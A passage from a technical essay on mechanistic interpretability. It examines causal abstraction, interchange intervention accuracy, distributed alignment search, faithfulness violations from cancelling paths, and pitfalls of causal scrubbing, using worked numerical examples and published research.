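They drop y3, merge y1 and y2, and then merge the new variable's values until it records only whether x1 ≥ x2. The resulting algorithm outputs x1 if x1 ≥ x2 and x2 otherwise, which is correct on every input.

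But the last step fails the requirement. Suppose a researcher copies y1 and y2 from the run on (3, 1), where they are 2 and 0, into the run on (1, 5). The algorithm then treats x1 as the larger number and predicts 1, but the network gives (2 + 0 + 6)/2 = 4. With (9, 1) as the source, the network gives 7. The activations encode both the sign and the size of the difference, and the output function uses the size. The model before the last merger keeps the size and passes. So an algorithm can predict every output correctly when no activations are replaced, use an intermediate variable that is easy to read off the activations, and still be wrong about how the network uses those activations.

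### Where autonomy and invariance come in

When a researcher overwrites the cluster for S, the matching intervention in the algorithm replaces the equation for S and keeps output = S + c. The network's and the algorithm's outputs can agree across many values of S only if the output equation still holds when S is changed. The test therefore checks whether the algorithm's equations are autonomous. The software guarantees autonomy for single neurons but not for these equations.

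Geiger and colleagues also want interventions on different variables to be independent. Setting two variables should give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice should leave only the later value. The three features from the previous section, which share two neurons at angles of 120 degrees, fail this condition. Suppose all the activations start at zero, and a researcher moves them along the first feature's direction until that feature has a value of 1. The researcher then moves them along the second feature's direction until the second feature has a value of 1, which lowers the first to 0.25. In the opposite order, the second feature ends at 0.25.

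How invariant the explanation must be depends on the range of cases in which the formula has to hold, which the theory doesn't specify. If ω translated only a few patches between a few inputs, satisfying the formula would mean little. In practice, researchers rely on interchange interventions, and Geiger and colleagues define the cluster maps only for values that some input produces. This keeps each copied value within the network's normal range, though values copied from several sources can still form a combination that no single input produces. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm should also specify the inputs for which the claim holds, since a new kind of input may produce cluster values that the map doesn't cover.

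### Interchange intervention accuracy

Most trained networks don't match a simpler algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. When the base and source inputs are always the same, patching changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

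A high score can come partly from experiments in which the algorithm predicts no change. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose the first pair matches in half of the inputs, and a researcher aligns "the first pair matches" with a neuron that has no effect on the output. If the network solves the task, this alignment still scores 50%, because in half of the experiments the first pair matches in both base and source or in neither, so the algorithm correctly predicts that patching the neuron won't change the output.

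Interchange intervention accuracy also treats all errors alike and averages over them. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one case of approximate abstraction, in which the researcher chooses a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the results. They consider an algorithm that adds only multiples of ten as an approximation to ordinary addition. If it rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding, its result is 10 less than the true sum rounded down the same way whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. The average error is 4.5, the largest error is 10, and the share of exact matches is 55%. For a network that controls something dangerous, the largest error may matter most, and interchange intervention accuracy does not measure it.

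### Learning a rotation

In both small networks above, each high-level variable had its own neurons, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also encode other information. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for the variable along directions in activation space. It rotates the axes of a layer, swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to bring the network's outputs after the swap closer to the algorithm's predictions.

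In the network from the previous sections, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2, the output is 2·x2 as long as x2 is no larger than x1. Let the proposed algorithm be T = x2, output = 2T. Let the base input be (3, 1), with activations (4, 2), and the source input be (5, 2), with activations (7, 3). Under the algorithm, copying T from the source into the base should give an output of 4. Neither neuron implements T, because copying h1 gives 7 − 2 = 5 and copying h2 gives 4 − 3 = 1.

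Suppose the search begins with the direction of h2 and turns it by an angle φ towards the diagonal along which h1 rises as h2 falls. Swapping the activations' component along the new direction gives an output of

3 − 2cos(2φ) + sin(2φ)

At φ = 0 the output is 1, which is 3 too low, and it rises at a rate of 2 per radian. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is (−3) × 2 = −6. A learning rate of 0.05 then turns the direction by 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, and the output rises to about 1.9. Further small steps lead to 45 degrees, where the swap changes the activations from (4, 2) to (5, 1) and the output is exactly 4. This is the direction in which h1 − h2 varies, and on these inputs h1 − h2 equals 2·x2.

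If the search had begun with h1, it would have found a different direction that also gives 4 for this pair. That direction fails with (5, 1) as the source, where the network gives 3.6 and the algorithm predicts 2. Researchers therefore train the rotation on many pairs and measure its accuracy on pairs they held back.

This extra freedom mattered on the hierarchical equality task. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that earlier work trained a network on the task and found no set of neurons that corresponded to either intermediate variable. Rotating one hidden layer revealed both. Geiger and colleagues had also built a network by hand in which groups of neurons lined up with the variables, so the need for a rotation came from training, not from the task.

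### Covering more inputs

The algorithm T = x2, output = 2T works only when x2 is no larger than x1. If x1 and x2 are whole numbers from 1 to 3, this condition holds for six of the nine possible pairs. For the other three, h2 is 0 and the output is x1 + x2. Swapping the direction found above always gives the base run the source's output, so the algorithm's prediction is right exactly when the source is one of the six pairs that meet the condition.

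| Inputs the claim covers | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 6 with x2 ≤ x1 | 100% |
| Those 6 and 1 other | 86% |
| Those 6 and 2 others | 75% |
| All 9 | 67% |

No other rotation could fix the failure in the last row. The inputs (2, 2) and (1, 3) produce the same hidden activations, 4 and 0, even though x2 is 2 in the first and 3 in the second, so nothing in that layer can represent x2 on all nine inputs.

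*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) reports the same kind of trade-off in GPT-2 small fine-tuned on two toy tasks. The paper assumes that the network may compute differently on different inputs, so it combines several simple algorithms, each responsible for some of the inputs. The more inputs a combination had to explain, the lower its interchange intervention accuracy. The method lets a researcher set the required accuracy and then look for the combination that covers the most inputs.

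For the nine inputs above, a combined model can use 2·x2 when x2 is no larger than x1 and x1 + x2 otherwise. It covers all nine with perfect accuracy, and it also makes predictions for larger numbers because its rule for choosing between the formulas is fixed in advance. A combination that assigns each input to whichever algorithm fits it makes no such predictions, and with enough pieces it would become a list of results. A combined model's accuracy therefore means little without the rule for choosing between its parts.

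### What counts as changing a high-level variable?

Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a simplified model in which each unit of LDL adds 2 to a heart disease score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. If LDL and HDL vary independently and by similar amounts, a model that includes only total cholesterol fits the ordinary data, with an effect of 0.5 per unit. But a treatment that raises total cholesterol by 1 unit raises the score by 2 if it works through LDL and lowers it by 1 if it works through HDL.

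If a treatment counts as an intervention on total cholesterol only when it has the predicted result, no experiment can refute the model. So the model can't be defended by dismissing both treatments as improper interventions on that ground, even though a treatment that raised LDL and HDL by half a unit each would change the score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as the model predicts.

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this problem is general. A causal model defines interventions as operations on its own equations, while an experimenter performs actions in the world, and something has to specify which actions count as which interventions. They list four conditions that such an interpretation might reasonably meet:

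- If an action has exactly the results the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

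Any interpretation that meets all four conditions is provably circular for every action that makes a difference. Such an interpretation counts an action as an intervention exactly when the results match the model's prediction, so every model that fits the ordinary data passes every experiment.

Giving up one of the conditions can make a model testable, but it creates new problems. For example, a researcher could count any action that sets a variable correctly, whatever else it changes. The cholesterol model then fails, as it should, but many sensible models would also fail because of a single action with unwanted side effects. A researcher could instead count only the simplest action, but would then need a measure of simplicity. In one example, a person can move to any of three positions on the left, two of which pay a reward and one a penalty. Going left pays a reward two times in three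 if the simplest action is moving to a random position on the left, but never if it is moving to the nearest one, which carries the penalty.

Jørgensen and colleagues see the same gap in causal abstraction. Under the map ω, an action counts as a high-level intervention if it counts as a matching low-level one, but this leaves open what makes it a low-level intervention. If the answer refers to a still more detailed model, the same question arises for that model, and so on without end. They grant that artificial neural networks are an exception, because a network is built as a causal model and it is clear what it means to set a neuron's value.

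The exception ends the regress, but it doesn't settle which changes to the neurons count as setting S. Constructive abstraction provides a good criterion. Any setting of the cluster that translates into S = 9 counts as setting S to 9, and all such settings must have the same effect. Total cholesterol fails this test because raising LDL and raising HDL have different effects. The one-bit variable in the network that computes the larger of two numbers also fails. The criterion is not circular as long as the researcher fixes the clusters and their maps before looking at the results.

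Distributed alignment search adjusts what counts as setting the variable until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, much as someone could defend total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease by counting only the treatments that worked. But the same rotation has to work for every pair of inputs, including pairs not used in the search. This requirement gives less protection against a false match when the map between the network and the algorithm is more flexible, since a flexible enough map can produce a match with an algorithm the network does not use.

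The problem is harder when the intervention is training. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. A developer might attempt this through reinforcement learning from human feedback or through constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. There is no shared convention for deciding whether these methods make the same change or different ones. Anyone making a causal claim about honesty would have to specify which other properties of the model may change along with it.

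### Implementation and explanation

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states is enough, even a rock might compute anything. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this idea precise. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of variables that loses no information, such as a rotation.

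Their case rests on Woodward's view that explanations answer what-if questions. If the abstraction holds, anyone who knows the algorithm can predict how each of its interventions will affect the network, and can control the network in terms that people understand, such as whether two shapes match. The account also helps to specify what an internal state represents. A state that represents "these two faces match" should carry that information, the system should use it, and it should be possible for the state to be wrong. If an experimenter sets the relevant variable to "different" while both faces are smiling, a system that has judged the first pair correctly gives the wrong answer, which shows that it was using the variable.

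The account depends on which redescriptions it allows, and Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that this choice is unsettled. If it allows any redescription, it becomes trivial again, because under mild assumptions every network then implements every algorithm that fits inside it. Most work on language models allows only linear redescriptions, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear one, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly.

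They also describe a circuit that solves hierarchical equality without separately computing whether the second pair matches. One part, D1, computes whether the first pair matches, and another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Comparing D1 with D2 still recovers the missing variable. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair did not match, the experimenter has to hold D1 at "no" and replace the function for D2 so that it answers yes exactly when the second pair differs. The redescribed circuit meets the formal requirement, yet few people would say it uses the two-step algorithm.

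Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs and after more training, not just explain its behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. A variable found on a narrow set of examples may not exist outside it. A child who has really learned the algorithm for hierarchical equality on shapes and faces should also succeed with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. A network's algorithm should likewise work on new inputs, which requires those inputs to affect the same variables as the old ones.

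This division is reasonable, but it makes implementation a fairly weak claim. The abstraction itself establishes control over the tested cases, but showing invariance beyond them requires further evidence about how the network encodes its variables. Some such evidence exists for linear encodings. In work that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, variables located by linear methods helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

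## What if two quantities in the network are equal only by accident?

Two quantities in a network can be equal throughout an experiment even though nothing in the mechanisms makes them equal. An explanation that names the wrong one will still fit every result. According to the stability objection, researchers should reject an explanation that is correct only because of such a coincidence, since the coincidence can end without any change in the mechanisms. The hypothesis y = 4 − h2 about the small network failed in this way.

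The coincidence may lie in the data, when two inputs always have the same value, or in the weights, when two paths through the network have equal and opposite strengths. A new input in which the two values differ can show that an equality in the data was accidental. But if two paths cancel on every input, a researcher has to change something inside the network to test whether the equality is accidental.

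### Two inputs that always agree

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, that can each be 0 or 1. An intermediate variable copies X1, and the output copies the intermediate variable:

X3 = X1

X5 = X3

Neither X2 nor a further variable, X4, affects the output. The only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

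The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables:

Y2 = Y1

Y3 = Y2

This would be a good explanation if Y1 stood for X1. The post matches Y1 with X2 instead, while Y2 stands for X3 and Y3 for X5. The explanation then implies that X2 causes the output, which is false.

It still passes the test for causal abstraction, because matching interventions have matching results. In the post, intervening on Y2 corresponds to setting X3 to the same value. The table gives the values of Y1, Y2 and Y3, and its last row uses an input from outside the original range.

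| Input | Intervention on Y2 | Network, translated | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Set to 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | None | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Set to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | None | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The post's author thinks that Geiger and colleagues' definition of abstraction has the same problem. A more recent definition, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), has it too. That definition measures how far an abstraction's output departs from the circuit's across the inputs of a given task. If the task contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the false explanation has an error of zero.

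The author rightly argues that agreement between the two models on every input under consideration does not make the explanation valid or resolve the puzzle, because the purpose of interpretability is to learn how a network computes its outputs and to use that knowledge on new inputs. For example, someone who discovers that a network adds two numbers can predict its answer to any sum. If agreement on a fixed list of inputs were enough, a table of those inputs and their outputs would be a perfect explanation, and nobody would need to look inside the network.

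A commenter pointed out that for any explanation valid on inputs numbered 1 to n, it is easy to construct a second network that behaves the same way on those inputs but adds 1 to its result on any later input. The explanation is valid for the second network on the original inputs but fails on the next one. The author agreed, found this unsurprising, and said that researchers should think harder about the assumptions that would make their methods reasonable. The puzzle differs from the commenter's example, where the explanation fails because a new mechanism becomes active. In the puzzle, no new mechanism appears on (1, 0), and the explanation was already wrong about how the network handled (0, 0) and (1, 1).

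The author also believes the puzzle points to a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction, but doesn't argue for this, and the claim seems too strong. The false explanation survives because the test includes no interventions on the inputs. Suppose setting Y1 to 1 also counts as an intervention, and corresponds to setting X2 to 1. On (0, 0), the explanation then predicts an output of 1, but the network gives 0. On Woodward's account, a claim that X2 causes the output is a claim about what would happen if someone changed X2 and left X1 alone. From (0, 0), that change produces the input (0, 1), so ruling out that input also rules out the one experiment that could test the claim.

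The same mistake is easier to detect further inside the network. Suppose X4 copies X2, and someone matches Y2 with X4 instead of X3. X3 and X4 are equal on every permitted input. But replacing X4's value in the run on (0, 0) with its value from the run on (1, 1) leaves the output at 0, while the explanation predicts 1.

Coincidences among inputs are common when researchers generate prompts from a template. If every prompt begins like "John and Mary went to the store", the second name is always the third word. An attention head that responds to "Mary" might be responding to a name or to the third word. Changing the names won't show which, so the researcher has to change the template.

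### Attaching a condition to the explanation

Another commenter on the puzzle wanted to keep explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. On this view, the explanation should state the condition x1 = x2. The author replied that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

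The author is right about the mechanism. The condition excludes every case in which X1 and X2 differ, and only those cases could show which of them matters. An explanation in terms of X1 makes the same predictions without the condition. Still, the condition would help someone who had to rely on the original explanation, because they could check each new input and stop trusting it whenever X1 and X2 differed.

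It is harder to know which condition to state. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and lists common ones for each method. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, and causal abstraction assumes that the network and algorithm still match under intervention. These assumptions are general enough to list in advance, but the condition x1 = x2 is specific to one set of inputs, and someone who believes that X2 causes the output has no reason to think of it. Anyone who has noticed the coincidence can run the network on (1, 0), which is better than only stating the condition.

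Statistical checks on the original data won't reveal the coincidence either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends bootstrap resampling, which repeats the analysis on many data sets drawn at random from the original one. This is a good way to find out whether a circuit depends on a handful of odd prompts. But every data set drawn from (0, 0) and (1, 1) has x1 = x2, so the false explanation would look perfectly reliable.

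### Two paths that cancel

In the next network, two activations copy the input, and the output adds them with opposite weights:

p = x

q = x

y = 2p − 2q

The output is 0 whatever x is, so the input seems to have no effect. Yet if a researcher copies p from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 3, the output becomes 10 − 6 = 4. The input affects p, and p affects the output, but the input doesn't affect the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that dependence in neural networks generally fails to carry over from link to link, which makes it risky to build a causal graph from separately tested links. It is just as risky to conclude that no path exists because there is no overall effect.

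Philosophers have discussed this problem since 1976, when Hesslow described a case involving birth control pills. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) writes the case as a set of linear equations. The pills can directly affect the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot. They also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk. Suppose taking the pills directly adds 2 to a risk score and lowers the chance of pregnancy by 0.5, and that pregnancy adds 4. The indirect effect is −0.5 × 4 = −2, which cancels the direct effect, so the pills appear in the data to have no effect on thrombosis risk.

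Measuring pregnancy as well doesn't help. Once pregnancy is held fixed, the pills and thrombosis are related again, but the same pattern would arise if the pills had no effect on thrombosis and thrombosis affected pregnancy. Observational data can't distinguish this false model from the true one. If pregnancy affected thrombosis only through a fourth variable, the pattern of dependences would show that something was wrong.

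To draw causal conclusions from such data, researchers usually assume that cancellations do not occur. The faithfulness assumption states that the only independences are those that the causal Markov condition implies. Pearl's closely related notion is stability. Let D be the graph, Θ the strengths of its connections, P the resulting probability distribution, and I(P) the set of independences in it. The distribution is stable if

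I(P(D, Θ)) ⊆ I(P(D, Θ′)) for every Θ′

Every independence must still hold after any change in the strengths. The cancelling network fails this condition, because changing one weight from −2 to −1.9 gives y = 0.1x.

Experiments can run into the same problem. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) considers a weaker assumption for experimental data, that intervening on a variable makes a difference to the variables downstream of it. Cancelling paths violate this assumption too, since y stays at 0 whatever value x is set to. To detect the effect of x on y, the intervention has to change one path without changing the other.

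### Why exact cancellation should be rare

The usual defence of faithfulness comes from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who proved that the parameter values that produce cancellations in linear models have measure zero, meaning they occupy no volume in the space of possible values. Suppose the two weights in the network above can each be any number between −3 and 3. The possible pairs fill a square with an area of 36, but the pairs that cancel exactly lie along one diagonal, which has no area. Weights drawn from any smooth distribution therefore have zero probability of lying on that diagonal.

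The same argument applies with more parameters. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026), an indirect path has strength ab and a direct path has strength c, so the paths cancel when c = −ab. The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, which has zero volume.

Approximate cancellation is more likely than exact cancellation. If an experimenter treats any total weight between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect, the line becomes a strip with an area of 1.19, or about 3.3% of the square. On average, about one in thirty such pairs of paths would look like an exact cancellation.

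The philosopher Andersen (2013) argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that apparent violations of faithfulness are as troublesome as real ones for anyone who doesn't already know the causal structure. Someone with access to a network's weights can often distinguish 0.05 from 0. But a researcher who keeps only the components with large effects may discard both of two cancelling paths, although each is strong on its own.

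### How training produces exact cancellation

The argument from probability assumes that parameters have a smooth random distribution. This is roughly true of a network's weights before training, but training moves them towards values that reduce the loss.

Let the two paths have weights a and b, so that y = ax + bx, and suppose the correct output is always 0. On the input x = 1, the squared error is (a + b)². Its derivative with respect to each weight is 2(a + b), so gradient descent always changes the two weights by equal amounts. Starting from a = 3 and b = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step subtracts 0.8 from each.

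| Step | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.72 | −0.28 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.432 | −0.568 | 0.864 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The difference between a and b stays at 2, and the sum shrinks by 40% at each step. The weights therefore approach 1 and −1, where the paths cancel exactly.

Almost any other starting point also leads to two paths that cancel. The exception is a start with a = b, where both weights end at 0 and no path remains. If the initial weights are random, that exception has probability zero. Training therefore makes exact cancellation certain, which reverses the original argument.

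In a LessWrong comment, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen raised a similar doubt about variables constructed for a purpose. The theorem covers linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, and it isn't clear why faithfulness should hold when someone designed the relations. In Jørgensen's example, two variables, Y and Z, both copy a variable X. X causes Y, but anyone who already knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X.

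Training makes the two paths cancel, but the strength of each path is accidental because it depends on the starting values. If training started from a = 2 and b = 0.5, it would end with strengths of 0.75 and −0.75. The particular strength of a path therefore has no significance, even though the output would be independent of the input however often someone repeated the training.

Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gradually removes pairs of paths like this. With a penalty of 0.01(a² + b²) and the same learning rate, the difference between a and b shrinks by 0.2% per step and takes about 350 steps to halve. The sum shrinks by about 40% per step, so the network would give nearly perfect answers long before the two paths had faded.

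Training also enforces the cancellation only on the inputs it uses. Suppose the first path contains a ReLU, so that y = a·ReLU(x) + bx. On x = 1 the loss and gradients are the same as before, and training again ends with a = 1 and b = −1. The output is 0 for every positive input, but on x = −3 it is 0 + 3 = 3. The explanation that the output does not depend on x is therefore stable under retraining but fails for negative x.

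### Regulated and evolved systems

Economists and philosophers of science have found similar cancellations in systems that someone or something keeps in balance. As the philosopher Naftali Weinberger recounts, Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover argued that faithfulness is likely to fail when a policymaker tries to make two effects cancel. For example, a central bank might raise interest rates to offset the effect of government spending on inflation. The more precisely it did this, the less related spending and inflation would look in the data, even though spending would still affect inflation.

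Andersen's argument about evolved systems starts with an analogy to the rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line would almost certainly be irrational, but people come across rational numbers all the time because they don't get their numbers by drawing them at random. Scientists don't draw the systems they study at random either. Organisms that fail to keep their internal conditions steady tend to die, so the survivors are disproportionately those whose mechanisms balance.

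Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides and the seasons. The slugs can seal off their soft outer tissue to stop the exchange of water and salt. Inside their muscle cells, two pumps work together to keep sodium and potassium in balance. Over the range of conditions in which the slugs normally live, their internal saltiness is independent of the water's, although the water affects it by several routes. Biologists know that salt matters to slugs, so they take this independence as a reason to look for a regulating mechanism, whereas someone with only the data would conclude that the two salt levels were unconnected.

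The slug example shows a limit of the stability objection. A chance cancellation disappears when conditions change, so testing under varied conditions will expose it. But the slug's balance persists because its mechanisms respond to those changes. An independence that holds across a wide range of conditions may therefore result from a very effective regulating mechanism, so it is not by itself evidence that two things are causally unconnected.

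Like a slug, a trained network can restore a broken balance, but only if training continues. If someone changes b from −1 to −0.9 after training ends, the output on x = 1 becomes 0.1 and stays there. If training continues, gradient descent moves the weights towards 0.95 and −0.95, and the output returns to 0.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that regulation doesn't always involve cancelling paths. The example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When a heavier load slows the engine, the governor opens the steam valve until the speed recovers. Load affects speed briefly but not in the long run, so whether the two look independent depends on the time scale. Weinberger expects such cases to be widespread and thinks the usual defences of faithfulness don't apply to them. But they aren't a problem for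 causal inference as long as each model represents the right time scale.

That seems a sensible way to treat training too. During training, the network's error changes the weights until the output no longer depends on x. The weights are fixed during a single run, however, and two strong paths lead from x to the output. These descriptions are compatible, but an explanation of the network's internals has to be about the single run.

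Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, offer a partial remedy for people who have only observational data. They split faithfulness into two weaker conditions that together support almost the same inferences, and this split makes some violations detectable. Andersen objects that their example of a regulated system, a thermostat, is far simpler than anything in biology. Researchers who study neural networks can do better by overwriting p and leaving q alone, but it is hard to know which paths to separate in a network with thousands of components.

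### When errors cancel on average

A coincidence can also arise in how researchers score an experiment. In causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the researcher draws a hypothesis as a graph of a few variables and states which part of the network computes each one. The method then tests the hypothesis by making every replacement of the network's activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

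Suppose the hypothesis is that part of a network computes only whether a number is greater than 3. When the number is 5, feeding that part an 8 instead should make no difference, whereas feeding it a 2 might. Anything irrelevant under the hypothesis can take its value from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements at random. It treats each path through the network as a separate copy, so different paths can carry different inputs. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the network's ordinary average loss. A large increase in loss counts against the hypothesis.

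Interchange interventions also test cases in which the output should change, but causal scrubbing tests only replacements that should have no effect. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it always passes. The false explanation in the two-input puzzle also passes, because any replacement has to keep X2 the same, and on (0, 0) and (1, 1) that keeps X1 the same too.

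*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests of the method on small computations with known workings. The method did well on a computation that adds four digits in a particular order. Of 24 hypotheses about the order, those equivalent to the true one had a loss of about 0, and hypotheses with more wrong steps had a greater loss. Shuffling the correct answers gave a loss of 68.2.

Causal scrubbing failed on a task with two binary inputs where the correct answer is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network always outputs the first input, but the hypothesis is that it outputs the second. This is the same mistake as in the two-input puzzle, except that all four combinations of inputs now occur equally often. Causal scrubbing keeps the second input and replaces the first at random, so the network outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

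| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Network's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and its average performance stays the same. By the usual measure, the false hypothesis accounts for all of the network's performance.

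This network is no better than guessing, so one could object that there was little performance to explain. The post's second example avoids this objection because its network does much better than chance. The task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1. The network computes the sum correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. Under the hypothesis, the last number is irrelevant. In a quarter of runs, scrubbing replaces 1 with −1, which lowers the output by 2 and makes the error 0. In another quarter, it replaces −1 with 1, and the error is 4. In the remaining half, nothing changes. The average error is still 2, whereas shuffling the correct answers gives an error of 6.

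According to the post, such cancellations are more likely when a network performs badly, because it has room to improve on some inputs. Varying the amount the network wrongly adds makes this precise.

| Amount wrongly added | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The false hypothesis passes only if the network is wrong by at least 2. It would have failed if the loss were squared error. When the network is wrong by 2, the squared error is 4 before scrubbing and averages 6 afterwards. In the example with two binary inputs, squaring makes no difference, because every error is 0 or 1.

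The authors recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average, which would expose both false hypotheses. Commenters went further and suggested comparing the network's outputs before and after scrubbing. This is safer because an output that moves from 2 too high to 2 too low has changed, even though its absolute error is the same. Another suggestion was to look for the most damaging replacement that the hypothesis permits. In the addition example, that means replacing −1 with 1, which doubles the error to 4. The authors agreed that this would avoid the problem in their main examples, but thought it might be a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

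One of the method's developers defended the average, arguing that researchers sometimes want to explain only why a network performs as well as it does, and that comparing outputs would penalize an explanation for leaving out harmless random noise. The developer also described causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and pointed out that "false hypotheses can make true predictions".

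A critic in the same discussion replied that a mechanism with no net effect on the average for one set of inputs may be crucial for another. The critic has the better argument whenever someone plans to use the explanation beyond the original test. In the addition example, the last number is irrelevant to the average error only while the network adds 2 by mistake. If a developer corrected the mistake, the network would still use the last number as before, but replacing that number at random would raise the average error from 0 to 1.

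## Can the search for an algorithm find one that is not there?

If the alignment map is flexible enough, a search can find an algorithm that the network does not use. Non-linear maps make this easy, but it can also happen with linear ones. Even when the map can only pick out groups of neurons, one network may fit several algorithms.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to test a huge number of candidate explanations one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

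Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose value fitted the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

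One neuron can have several readings because a logic gate has only two values, while a neuron can have many. Suppose a neuron computes a + b, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "a or b" if everything above 0.5 counts as true, and "a and b" if the cut-off is 1.5 instead. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, but thousands remained in this network.

The number of circuits is less worrying than it seems, because a network with spare capacity may well contain several that can do the task. Running a circuit alone shows that it can do the task, but not that the intact network relies on it. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because each correctly predicted the results of interventions on the network.

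As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because they had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging, since language models do many tasks at once. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may be different, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

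### Maps that can match anything

In those experiments, each step of an algorithm had to match a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction rules out more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. Every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

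- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

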